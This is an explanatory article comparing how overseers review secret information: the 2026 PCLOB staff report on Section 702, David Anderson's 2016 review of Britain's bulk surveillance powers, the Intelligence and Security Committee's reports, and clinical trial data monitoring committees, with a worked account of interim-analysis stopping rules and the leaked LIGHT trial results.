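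### Whether the 2026 report is the board's work

Critics rejected the report as soon as it came out. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a "BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU said it was the work of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. Ron Wyden said Williams was telling Trump to do more warrantless spying.

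A spokesperson for the board replied that the staff had followed rules for operating without a quorum, which a full board had adopted in October 2024. This is a good answer to any suggestion that the staff lacked authority to publish. Democrats held a majority when the board adopted those rules, and the board also had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024.

But approving a project is different from approving its conclusions. The cover labels the document a staff report, and the staff acknowledge in the first footnote that no quorum of members voted on it. In that sense the critics are right that it is not the board's work. Readers can easily miss this because the staff repeatedly wrote "PCLOB assesses", as if the members had agreed.

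It is harder to tell how far the report reflects Williams's own opinions. Its approval of the programme fits her 2023 dissent, but the staff also drew on findings by the Justice Department's inspector general and the FISA Court that the FBI was improving. The staff also published the awkward figures on politically sensitive searches. Wyden exaggerated, because the staff wanted agents to run "lawful and appropriate" searches that they might be avoiding, and the board's job has always included weighing security against privacy.

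The omissions are more troubling. The staff did not discuss the 2023 majority's main recommendation, court approval for searching the data for Americans, although Congress was about to debate it again. They cited a 2019 appeals ruling in the Hasbajrami case to show that the collection was lawful, but left out the February 2025 ruling in the same case that such searches require a warrant. In 2014 and 2023, a member who thought the report had left out something important could say so in a separate statement. LeBlanc, Felten or Franklin would very likely have done so in 2026. The public could not check the classified evidence in any of the three years, but in 2014 and 2023 it could see where members who had read it disagreed.

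The report also covers only the procedures that the FISA Court approved in 2025. The court issued its opinion on the next year's procedures 16 days before the report came out. That opinion is still secret, but Wyden says the court found serious violations of Americans' rights. Congress set up the board to review such findings and explain them to the public, but the board would need three members to open an inquiry.

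## Britain's Independent Reviewer and the 2016 review of bulk surveillance powers

Britain gives one lawyer much of the work that PCLOB's five members do in the United States. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reads secret material, questions police and intelligence officers, and reports publicly on how terrorism laws work in practice. In 2016 the Reviewer at the time, the barrister David Anderson, examined whether Britain's intelligence agencies had good reason to collect data in bulk. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposed the powers, called his report the most detailed examination of them (*David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, 2016).

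### One lawyer with access to secrets

The Home Secretary appoints the Reviewer, who works part-time with a few assistants. Rupert Jones, a former judge, took over on 23 November 2026 from Jonathan Hall, who had held the post since 2019, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). Jones also reviews the laws against spying and sabotage by foreign states.

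The Reviewer must report every year, and the Home Secretary must lay the report before Parliament. Ministers can reject the recommendations but cannot lawfully suppress the report. They have some control over its timing, and Hall's report on 2024 came out only in April 2026. The Reviewer also has no legal power to demand documents, so the job depends on the agencies' cooperation.

Hall's last annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), described plots by lone attackers, inspiration from online material and the involvement of children. Hall also warned that the government risked stretching terrorism law beyond its purpose by using it against activist groups such as Palestine Action, a pro-Palestinian group that ministers had banned, as Tabahriti (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech*. But he also supported some wider powers, and on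 his recommendation the government introduced a power to designate state-linked organisations involved in hostile activity against Britain.

### Why the opposition asked for a review

In March 2016 the government introduced the Investigatory Powers Bill, which was meant to replace a tangle of surveillance laws with a single clear one. Its most disputed parts covered four "bulk" powers, which let the agencies gather data on large numbers of people whom nobody suspects of anything:

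- **Bulk interception.** GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, copies traffic from selected links in the international cable network and searches it for foreign targets.
- **Bulk acquisition.** Phone and internet companies hand over records of their customers' communications, without the content. The power resembles the American phone records programme, and the government kept it secret until November 2015.
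- **Bulk equipment interference.** GCHQ hacks many devices abroad, including some whose users it cannot identify in advance.
- **Bulk personal datasets.** The agencies keep databases about many people, such as travel records, although most of those people are of no interest to them.

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, won the Labour opposition's support for the bill largely by agreeing to an independent review of these powers, according to Engadget's *Review concludes UK bulk surveillance powers are necessary* (2016). Keir Starmer, who was handling the bill for Labour, wrote to the security minister, John Hayes, that the review should cover whether the powers were necessary as well as useful. Hayes replied the same day that this was "absolutely the case". But Anderson's terms of reference were only to examine the "operational case" for the powers, not to decide whether they were necessary.

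### Choosing a team in two months

The House of Lords was due to debate the bulk powers in early September, so Anderson had about two months. The highest level of security clearance takes around six months to obtain, or four if officials hurry. He therefore had to choose people who already had it.

In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) explained why he chose the three members of his review team. Bob Nowill was GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005 and could understand its systems. Gordon Meldrum, a former intelligence director at the National Crime Agency, had used the agencies' intelligence in investigations. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had worked as a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents a suspect's interests in secret hearings.

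Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group, objected that two of the three members of Anderson's review team came from bodies that produced or used this intelligence. Anderson replied that nobody without detailed knowledge of GCHQ's secret systems could have challenged its technical claims, and that Nowill, one of the two, was independent-minded. Both points are fair. The FISA Court has a similar difficulty in choosing its amici (outside advisers). Anderson would have had a wider choice if the government had given some independent experts security clearance in advance.

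### Testing the agencies' success stories

The government had already published 19 short examples, some of them hypothetical, to justify the powers. Liberty complained that the examples were too vague to assess, and Anderson agreed. He put the burden of proof on the agencies and asked for the records behind their claims.

The intelligence agencies gave Anderson about 60 detailed case studies. His team questioned some 85 intelligence officials, watched analysts at work and compared many of the accounts with intelligence reports written at the time. But the checking was uneven. For nine of the 13 interception cases, the team could question people who knew the operations and see the underlying documents. GCHQ supplied the other four later, and the team did not examine them in the same way, though Anderson and McGahey already knew something about two.

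Anderson also asked for the agencies' internal documents discussing how useful the powers were, including any that hurt their case. The agencies said nobody had asked for this before, but they gave him a large quantity without redactions. An agency has less reason to exaggerate in a paper for its own managers than in a briefing for a reviewer. Some of the papers were weaker evidence than others, and Anderson pointed out that GCHQ had written one enthusiastic account of bulk interception as part of a bid for funding.

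The documents also revealed failures. One GCHQ paper described "shortcomings" in its hacking, and others recorded cases in which targeted computers had stopped working properly. But the agencies had barely tried to measure how often bulk interception failed to produce what they wanted. Anderson suspected that they had thought its value too obvious to need measuring.

For each case, the team asked whether the agency could have got the same result in a less intrusive way. When kidnappers took hostages in Afghanistan, for example, GCHQ used bulk interception to find them within 72 hours. It then learned from the kidnappers' messages that the hostages were in immediate danger, and British forces rescued them. GCHQ had no earlier intelligence, and a warrant aimed at particular phones would not have been feasible there. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception one or more hostages would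 very probably have died.

In a less dramatic case in 2014, MI5, the domestic security service, used bulk phone records to trace a threat against an embassy in London to a known hoaxer, which saved the police an expensive operation. Managers at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said they would always find ways to recruit agents without bulk datasets, but that the work would be slower and riskier.

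### The verdicts and the recommendation

Anderson found a "proven operational case" for the three powers already in use, and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" one for bulk hacking.

| Power | Use at the time | Anderson's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk interception | Source of just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports | Vital across GCHQ's work |
| Bulk acquisition | Contributed to about 5 per cent of GCHQ's reports; MI5 made 20,042 applications to search the data in 2015 | Crucial in several fields, including counter-terrorism |
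| Bulk personal datasets | Used daily; around 80 per cent of MI6's intelligence operations staff had access | Of great use |
| Bulk equipment interference | Never used | Likely to be useful, but needs very considerable caution |

Anderson made one recommendation, for a panel of technical experts with high security clearance to work for the new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who would oversee the agencies' use of the powers. The panel would advise on how changing technology affected the powers and how the agencies could intrude less on privacy. Parliament adopted the idea, and the European Court of Human Rights mentioned the panel in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a challenge to bulk interception. The commissioner now has a standing group of cleared experts, which Anderson did not have.

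### Describing secret cases in public

The prime minister had the final decision on what to publish, and officials checked the text for errors and secrets. Anderson said the officials asked for some relatively minor changes and did not press him to change his views. The report came out with no redactions, whereas the Senate had spent months in 2014 negotiating over what the CIA wanted to black out. Anderson could have added a secret annex for the prime minister and Parliament's intelligence committee, but decided against it because the people he was writing for could not have read it.

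He avoided redactions by writing for the public from the start. For most cases, the annexes describe which agency was involved, what kind of data it used, what it found and what happened next, but they leave out names and technical methods. In one case, police were looking for a man who had contacted a suspect in a child abuse investigation. They knew his online username, but he had registered it with false details, so the service provider could not identify him. GCHQ searched its bulk data and found other contact details that led the police to his real name. The man pleaded guilty to multiple charges, including two counts of sexual abuse.

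Readers cannot check this story, but they can follow why the ordinary method failed. In another case, the government had described how GCHQ found an extremist in contact with a suspected attack planner in Syria. Liberty argued that analysts could have found the extremist by following the contacts of people they were already watching. Anderson answered this objection by disclosing one more detail, that the extremists had been switching between several means of communication, so tracing contacts within one of them would not have led to the man's unknown email address.

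If a report is written around its secrets instead of redacted, readers may think it is complete because no black bars show that something is missing. Anderson partly solved this by admitting some of the gaps. For example, he wrote that he could not explain publicly why MI5 searched the bulk phone records so often.

### What the review did not settle

Anderson did not decide whether the powers were proportionate (whether their benefits justified intruding on so many people's privacy) or whether the bill had adequate safeguards, because the government had left those questions to Parliament. He warned that passing every useful power into law would lead to "a police state".

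Liberty's main complaint was that Anderson had not tested necessity either, despite what Hayes had promised Starmer. This is partly right. Anderson avoided the word "necessity" in his conclusions because it could imply a judgment about proportionality, but he did ask in each case whether other methods would have worked, which is a large part of what most people mean by necessity.

Liberty also said Anderson had ignored its preferred alternative, which was to filter the traffic on a cable for known targets before storing any of it. He had in fact described a similar GCHQ process, which compares passing traffic with a list of phone numbers and email addresses and discards whatever doesn't match. The bill classed this as bulk interception because GCHQ must briefly hold a copy of all the traffic, and Anderson doubted that Liberty objected to it. But GCHQ also ran more complex searches on a larger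 store of unselected data. Liberty's method could not replace those searches, because analysts used them to find people who were not yet on any list.

A more serious weakness is that the agencies picked the cases. At Anderson's request, they also drew up the categories he used to classify the benefits. He acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of their work. With 60 well-documented successes, he could show that the powers sometimes achieved a lot, but not how often they did so or how much effort the agencies had wasted.

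His standard was also fairly generous. He asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" at any stage of an operation, including by ruling people out, because he thought it simplistic to require that it had stopped an attack by itself. The American phone records programme might also have passed that test, although PCLOB thought it had little value.

Liberty thought two months was far too short for the review, and noted that PCLOB had spent more than six months on a single programme. It also worried that Anderson had already made up his mind, since he had written in 2015 that he had "not the slightest doubt" about the value of bulk interception. Anderson answered that he was "not too proud to change" his mind, and that this time he had expert help and much more evidence.

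### What courts and later events showed

Later rulings mostly concerned the rules governing the powers. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled that bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets had breached human rights law for years, until the government acknowledged them in 2015. In 2020 the European Union's highest court held that governments could not make companies hand over communications records indiscriminately, even for national security. Britain was then completing its departure from the EU, which limited the ruling's effect there.

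The European Court of Human Rights gave its final judgment on bulk interception in May 2021. It accepted that states could use the method and that no alternative could fully replace it, as Anderson had concluded. But the judges had his report, so their agreement does not independently confirm his conclusion. They also found that Britain's old system had broken the law, partly because ministers had approved the warrants without independent authorisation. The 2016 act had already added approval by a judge.

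In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully kept people's data between 2014 and 2019. Anderson's team had visited MI5 in the middle of that period. The ruling does not contradict his report, because he assessed whether the data was useful and the case concerned how MI5 stored and deleted it. But anyone who read his favourable report as a general assurance about MI5's handling of data would have been wrong.

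His prediction that GCHQ would use bulk hacking only sparingly soon proved wrong. In December 2018, the security minister told Parliament's intelligence committee that GCHQ would need bulk hacking more often than the government had expected.

The government asked Anderson to look at the law again in 2023, when he was no longer the Reviewer. *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) dealt mainly with the Home Office's proposed amendments and did not give the public a new team's opinion of his 2016 verdicts. It supported lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, with conditions on which datasets could qualify. Parliament changed the law in 2024.

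### Parliament's committee and the PRISM statement

Parliament has its own cleared overseer, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose nine members come from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. Under a 2013 law, the committee must send its reports to the prime minister before publication, and the prime minister can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The prime minister must consult the committee first, and the committee must tell readers if anything has been removed. Unlike the US Senate, Parliament has no special procedure for publishing the committee's secrets over the government's objection.

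The Intelligence and Security Committee gave its best-known assurance soon after Edward Snowden's leaks. Newspapers had reported that GCHQ was receiving data from PRISM, an NSA programme that collected messages from American internet companies, and critics alleged that GCHQ was using the programme to get around British law. The committee examined lists of the operations and people involved, and questioned GCHQ's director "in detail", according to The Independent. It called the allegation "unfounded" in its *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme*, published on 17 July 2013. William Hague, the foreign secretary, said in *Foreign Secretary responds to Intelligence and Security Committee statement on GCHQ* that the committee had cleared GCHQ of "illegal activity".

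In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving this data had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them during the case. Human rights law requires the public to have some idea of the rules that govern surveillance, and these rules had been secret. This was the tribunal's first ruling against the intelligence agencies.

The committee and the tribunal answered different questions. The committee had found that ministers signed warrants in the cases it examined, and the tribunal did not find that GCHQ had avoided the need for them. The committee had also said that it would consider whether the law was adequate. Even so, Hague's summary was wrong, and anyone who read the word "unfounded" would not have expected the arrangements to turn out to be unlawful. Because the committee's members could read the secret rules, they may have found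 it harder to notice that the secrecy itself was the legal problem.

### Two reports on rendition

The committee's record on rendition is worse. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA secretly moved prisoners between countries, often to places where interrogators mistreated them. In July 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in what it called "extraordinary rendition". Seven months later, the government admitted that, contrary to earlier American assurances, two American rendition flights had stopped on the British island of Diego Garcia in 2002. In 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, papers found in Tripoli showed that MI6 had helped with the rendition of two of his opponents to Libya in 2004.

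The committee returned to the subject with stronger powers and saw about 40,000 original documents. In June 2018 it reported that British agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations in 28 cases, and had offered or contributed money for such operations in three cases. In 232 cases, British officers continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment.

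Even this second inquiry was incomplete. May, by then prime minister, refused to let the committee interview junior officers who had been involved, and the committee ended its work early because it could not give a full account without them. Two years earlier, Anderson had questioned dozens of intelligence staff, including front-line analysts. The government had a strong reason to help him because it needed Parliament to approve the powers, but it had little to gain from letting officers talk about the mistreatment of prisoners.

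### The delayed Russia report

The prime minister's control over publication was most controversial in 2019. On 17 October, after months of discussion with the agencies about what to remove, the committee sent Boris Johnson the final version of its report on Russian activity against Britain. He did not clear it before Parliament dissolved for the December election. The government said the usual checks took time, but Dominic Grieve, the committee's chairman, said the agencies had already cleared the report and he knew of no good reason for the delay. During the campaign, the Sunday Times reported some of what the committee had learned, from a source who has never been publicly identified.

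Johnson approved publication the day after he won the election. But the old committee had ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved, and only a new one could publish the report. Parliament did not appoint the new members until July 2020. They elected Julian Lewis as chairman over a fellow Conservative, Chris Grayling, who was reportedly Johnson's choice. The party then expelled Lewis from its group in Parliament.

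The new committee published the report on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it. It found that the government had not properly looked for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The members had agreed the redactions with the agencies, but they could not make the prime minister release the report before the general election.

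## How trial monitoring committees see results and keep them secret

While a blinded trial runs, its data monitoring committee (DMC) sees how the patients on each treatment are doing. The trial's sponsor does not see these results, whereas an intelligence agency already knows the secrets that its overseers read. The sponsor therefore has little opportunity to show the committee only the flattering results. But it usually chooses the committee's members, pays them and decides whether to follow their advice.

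### Why the people running a trial should not see its results

Early trial results can change a great deal. The VALUE trial compared two blood pressure drugs, valsartan and amlodipine, in about 15,000 patients. *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) gives its figures at two dates. By August 2000, 178 patients on valsartan had died, compared with 141 on amlodipine, a 25 per cent higher risk. By December 2003 the totals were 841 and 818, and the difference in risk had shrunk to 2 per cent. Some of amlodipine's early advantage was real, because patients on valsartan still had 17 per cent more heart attacks at the end of the trial. But a doctor who saw only the first figures might have concluded that valsartan was causing deaths.

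Early results have also ruined trials by changing what doctors and patients did. At Princess Margaret Hospital, investigators testing radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer regularly received interim results, which suggested that the radiotherapy did not help. Enrolment dwindled, and the trial ended with only 125 patients. Researchers needed another trial to establish that the early impression was right.

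In a trial of the kidney cancer drug sorafenib, early results showed that the drug delayed the growth of tumours. After these results were released, patients in the control group could switch to sorafenib. That may have been good for those patients, but the two groups no longer received clearly different treatments, so the trial could not show whether the drug helped people live longer.

The committee has to compare the groups because individual cases often cannot show that a drug is dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a new diabetes drug. People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so a doctor who sees one in a trial cannot tell whether the drug caused it. If 40 patients on the drug and only 20 on placebo have had heart attacks, there is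 reason to worry, but only someone who knows which treatment each patient got can make that comparison.

The sponsor could count the results itself, but it has a stake in them. It may also need to change the trial halfway through, for example because another study has shown that the planned dose is too low. If the sponsor has not seen the results, nobody can suspect it of making the change to rescue a failing drug.

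### The rules

An advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed formal monitoring committees in 1967. At first, mainly large government trials used them, and drug companies began to use them widely in the 1990s. US regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which researchers may enrol patients without their consent. For other trials, the FDA offers non-binding advice, and it strongly recommends a committee when participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

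The 2006 guidance is still current. The FDA proposed a replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but the agency's website still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The draft keeps most of the procedure and accounts for newer practices, such as having one committee monitor all the trials of a drug.

The international standard for running trials, ICH E6, has also been revised. The main part of the third revision took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, and a second annex will follow on 15 January 2027, according to *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, a page from the EU's medicines regulator, EMA. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research, proposed new monitoring rules on 2 November 2026. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, the rules would require a monitoring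 plan for all clinical research NIH supports, almost two-thirds of which consists of studies other than trials.

### From charter to recommendation

A committee starts with a written charter, which either the sponsor or the committee can draft. Both should agree on it before anybody analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see, who may attend and what it may recommend. If the members set these procedures later, critics could suspect the results had influenced the choice.

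The sponsor appoints the members, sometimes with a steering committee of doctors and other experts who lead the trial. A DMC can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one should be a statistician. The FDA advises that members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving. Doctors who treat patients in the trial should not serve, because knowing the results could affect whom they enrol. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. But the FDA also warns against defining independence so strictly that it excludes the researchers who know most. David Anderson faced the same difficulty when he chose his team to review Britain's bulk powers.

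A statistician who is not on the committee, and is preferably from outside the sponsor, prepares the unblinded results and presents them to the committee but does not vote. The committee also has its own statistician, who votes and can question the analysis.

Some people have argued that even the committee should see the groups labelled only "Group A" and "Group B", so that members judge the figures more objectively. The FDA disagrees, because members should react differently depending on which group is doing worse. A worrying trend among patients on a new drug may justify stopping the trial, while an equally strong trend in the drug's favour may not. Many committees compromise by printing coded reports and sending members the key separately, so that a lost report doesn't reveal which group received which treatment.

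Each meeting usually has two main parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the trial's leaders can discuss matters such as recruitment, missing data and dropouts. They then leave, and the committee members and the statistician compare the treatment groups in a closed session. Afterwards the committee most often recommends that the sponsor continue the trial. Less often, it recommends changing the trial, pausing enrolment or stopping.

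If the committee wants no changes, its whole report can be "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." A longer explanation might let the sponsor guess how well the drug is working. If the committee recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's advice. The FDA asks sponsors to report every recommendation that concerns safety, and regulations require them to report some of the underlying findings. After the trial, the agency can request the committee's minutes and the data behind each interim analysis to check what the members knew when they recommended continuing the trial.

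### Why five looks raise the false positive rate

Even if a drug does nothing, the two groups in a trial will differ a little by chance. Statisticians often measure the difference with *z*, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance would typically produce. At the usual 5 per cent level, a trial counts as positive if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A drug that does nothing has a 5 per cent chance of crossing either threshold in a single test at the end.

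If a committee tested the results five times and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. But each test includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results are correlated. With equally spaced looks, the correlation between *z* at look *i* and *z* at a later look *j* is √(*i*/*j*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. These correlations reduce the probability of a false alarm to about 14 per cent, still nearly three times the intended 5 per cent.

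The usual solution is a stopping boundary, a threshold set in advance that is stricter than 1.96. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Look | Share of data | Chance of a false alarm so far, if every test uses 1.96 | O'Brien–Fleming threshold for *z* | Equivalent significance level |
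| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

With these thresholds, a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing at any of the five looks combined.

The first threshold is so strict because a fifth of the data gives a very imprecise estimate. To pass at that point, a drug must appear five times as beneficial as it would need to appear at the end, and a modestly effective drug will almost never look that good by luck. The strict early looks also use up hardly any of the permitted 5 per cent, so the final threshold can be only slightly above the 1.96 that a trial with no interim looks would use. The statistician Stuart Pocock's rule instead uses 2.41 at all five looks. It lets a trial stop earlier, but a trial that finishes with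 a *z* of 2.2 would fail under Pocock's rule and succeed under O'Brien and Fleming's.

The boundaries are advisory. Members may recommend continuing after the results cross one, for example because the drug works but may also be damaging patients' livers. But if they stop a trial for benefit before the results reach the boundary, the 5 per cent guarantee no longer holds. They usually need less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. A false alarm about harm could deprive future patients of a useful drug, but waiting for certainty could injure people already in the trial.

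### When a trial is unlikely to succeed

A committee may also recommend stopping a trial for futility, because the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Members can judge this using conditional power, which is the probability that the trial will end with a positive result, given the results so far and an assumption about the results still to come.

The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the planners gave a trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for, and halfway through *z* is only 0.5. The first half of the data contributes 0.5 × √½, or about 0.35, to the final *z*. The second half must therefore contribute about 1.61 for the total to reach 1.96. If the drug works as well as the planners hoped, the second half will contribute 1.62 on average, so the trial still has about an even chance. If the weak trend seen so far continues, the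 chance is about 4 per cent, and if the drug does nothing, it is about 1 per cent. (These figures ignore the small correction for repeated looks.)

A committee would let this trial continue if it trusted the original plan, but would probably stop it if it trusted the current trend. Stopping for futility cannot produce a false claim that a drug works, but it can end the trial of a useful drug.

### The LIGHT trial

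The best-documented leak of interim results came from a sponsor, Orexigen, which had developed a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion and was later sold as Contrave. The pill slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and two earlier weight-loss drugs had left the market because they harmed the heart. The FDA therefore asked for a trial, called LIGHT, before it would approve the pill.

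*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which this secrecy failed. The trial randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people at increased risk of heart disease to naltrexone-bupropion or a placebo. The investigators counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, and compared the groups using a hazard ratio, the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug.

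After about a quarter of the trial's planned 378 events, Orexigen had to show that the drug did not double the risk, and the FDA could then approve it. At the end of the trial, the company had to rule out an increase of 40 per cent. A small team at Orexigen would see the early result so that it could apply for approval, but the company's business leaders and everyone running the trial were not supposed to know it.

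In November 2013 the DMC gave Orexigen the first result, a hazard ratio of 0.59, which suggested that the drug cut the risk by 41 per cent. The FDA approved the drug on 10 September 2014, but complained that far more people had learned the result than the application required. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that the FDA said the company had shared the result widely among its staff and with business partners. The agency decided that it could no longer rely on LIGHT to answer the second question, though it encouraged the company to finish the trial.

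In March 2015 a patent and a filing with the US financial regulator made the result public. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, and news reports described the result as evidence that the drug protected the heart. The halfway analysis, ready that same month, was much less favourable.

| Stage of LIGHT | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
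| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39–0.90 (95%) |
| 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57–1.34 (99.7%) |
| End of trial, 64% of planned events | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65–1.38 (99.7%) |

Between the first two analyses, 43 events occurred on placebo and 55 on the drug. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who chaired the steering committee, said the new results did not confirm the benefits claimed in the patent, according to PACE-CME, a medical education site. On 12 May 2015 his committee recommended ending the trial, and the companies agreed. The committee also released some of the halfway results to correct the impression the patent had created. Nissen told TCTMD that the committee's members had not wanted to stop the trial but had no choice.

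The stopping boundaries show why the first result deserved little confidence. A hazard ratio of 0.59 with that confidence interval corresponds to a *z* of about 2.5, which would be significant in a single final test, but the O'Brien–Fleming formula requires about 4.1 a quarter of the way through a trial. Nineteen people on placebo had died of cardiovascular disease, compared with five on the drug. Most of that difference came from people who had already stopped taking their pills, of whom 12 had died in the placebo group and one in the drug group. This was also suspicious, because a drug is unlikely to protect people who no longer take it.

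The final interval includes both a 35 per cent reduction in risk and a 38 per cent increase, so the later figures do not rule out a benefit. Nissen and colleagues concluded that the drug's safety for the heart was still uncertain and that a new trial would take at least three or four years. The leak therefore misled the public about a benefit and delayed the answer to the FDA's safety question.

The leak came from Orexigen, the company being overseen, and not from the DMC, which Thomas Fleming chaired. The DMC had given Orexigen the result because the approved plan required it. Snowden's leak also came from the overseen side, since he worked for an NSA contractor. Orexigen, unlike the committee's members, had an obvious commercial reason to publicise a favourable result. AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* reports a warning from the public health experts Joshua Sharfstein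 and Bruce Psaty that more breaches could force the FDA to demand complete safety trials before approval. They called approval based on interim safety data "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement".

### The dispute over sharing interim results

Patients have a good argument for seeing interim results, since they take the risk. In the 1990s, surgeons began several trials of keyhole surgery for colon cancer. They expected patients to recover faster than after open surgery, but feared that the cancer might return more often. The monitoring committee and investigators of one trial, COST, published the quality-of-life results while the trial was running, because they thought they owed this information to patients deciding whether to enrol.

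Others have argued that sharing early results keeps investigators enthusiastic, or that doctors need the results to treat patients outside the trial. The statistician Edward Korn made the second argument about non-inferiority trials, which test whether a treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Fleming and colleagues responded with the example of a trial comparing two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine. At the first two interim analyses, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval would have shown zalcitabine to be worse, but the final results did not. They also cited a British research group, DAMOCLES, which had rejected the idea that sharing early results helps recruitment.

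The colon cancer trials are a harder case because results on how quickly patients recover can be complete and reliable years before anybody knows whether their cancer will return. One compromise is to publish the early results with a warning, as the COST investigators did when they told surgeons not to offer the operation to cancer patients until the long-term results were in. But another of the trials, CLASICC, published its short-term results with a prediction that the long-term outcomes would probably be similar. Keyhole operations outside the trials then increased substantially. Many surgeons chose the operation before they had the evidence on cancer, though this does not show that they chose wrongly.

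Even sharing interim results with a trial's own leaders can cause trouble. The ADAPT trial tested whether the painkillers naproxen and celecoxib could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In December 2004 another trial found that celecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. ADAPT's steering committee looked at its own interim results, stopped the trial and announced concerns about both drugs, although the extra events among people taking naproxen could easily have been due to chance. Fleming and colleagues say that the data monitoring committee had disagreed, but their source is a personal communication, so readers cannot check it.

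Their examples show that early results can mislead, but not how often. They chose cases that support confidentiality, and in the rectal cancer trial the early results were right. But the argument for secrecy does not depend on early results usually being wrong, because releasing even correct ones can stop a trial from reaching a reliable answer.

The two sides also disagree about what researchers owe to participants. Someone who joins a blinded trial may spend months on the treatment that is doing worse, while a committee knows this and says nothing because the evidence is not yet strong enough. The participant takes this risk so that future patients can benefit from a better answer. Asking for consent in advance makes this fairer, as long as participants understand that the committee may wait for stronger evidence than they themselves would want.

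### Who pays the committee

In a company's trial, the company normally pays the committee members who are judging its drug. The FDA accepts these fees as an exception to its rule against financial ties. But a member who hopes to serve on the company's next committee has a reason to be lenient, and the company can avoid appointing anyone known for stopping trials.

Blinding reduces this problem but does not remove it. A sponsor that does not know the results cannot easily press the committee to interpret a particular figure favourably. But both the company and the committee members know that the company would rather not hear that its drug is dangerous. Payment by a government agency would remove the commercial motive, though an agency that funds a trial may also want it to succeed. The FDA noted in 2006 that government sponsors can have different kinds of conflicts of interest.

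A fund that collected fees from many companies could pay committee members without making them depend on one sponsor, but it would help much less if the sponsor still chose the members.

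## What the public learns when a trial is stopped early

On 10 October 2023 the drug company Novo Nordisk announced that it would stop FLOW, a trial of its diabetes drug semaglutide in people with kidney disease. The monitoring committee had recommended stopping because the drug was working. The company gave no figures and had not seen any itself. The next day, shares in DaVita and Fresenius Medical Care, which run dialysis clinics, fell by more than 15 per cent. Novo Nordisk published the main result in March 2024. The drug had reduced major kidney problems and deaths from kidney or heart disease by 24 per cent. The full paper followed in May.

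A committee's recommendation is private, but a sponsor that acts on it can hardly keep the decision secret. Hundreds of doctors have to tell their patients, and a publicly traded company usually has to tell its shareholders quickly too. The data are published later, because patients must come in for final visits and the investigators must check the records and write a paper. Until then, doctors and investors know little more than that the trial has stopped.

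### What "continue as planned" reveals

An outsider can learn a little from a recommendation to continue, but only by knowing the stopping boundary.

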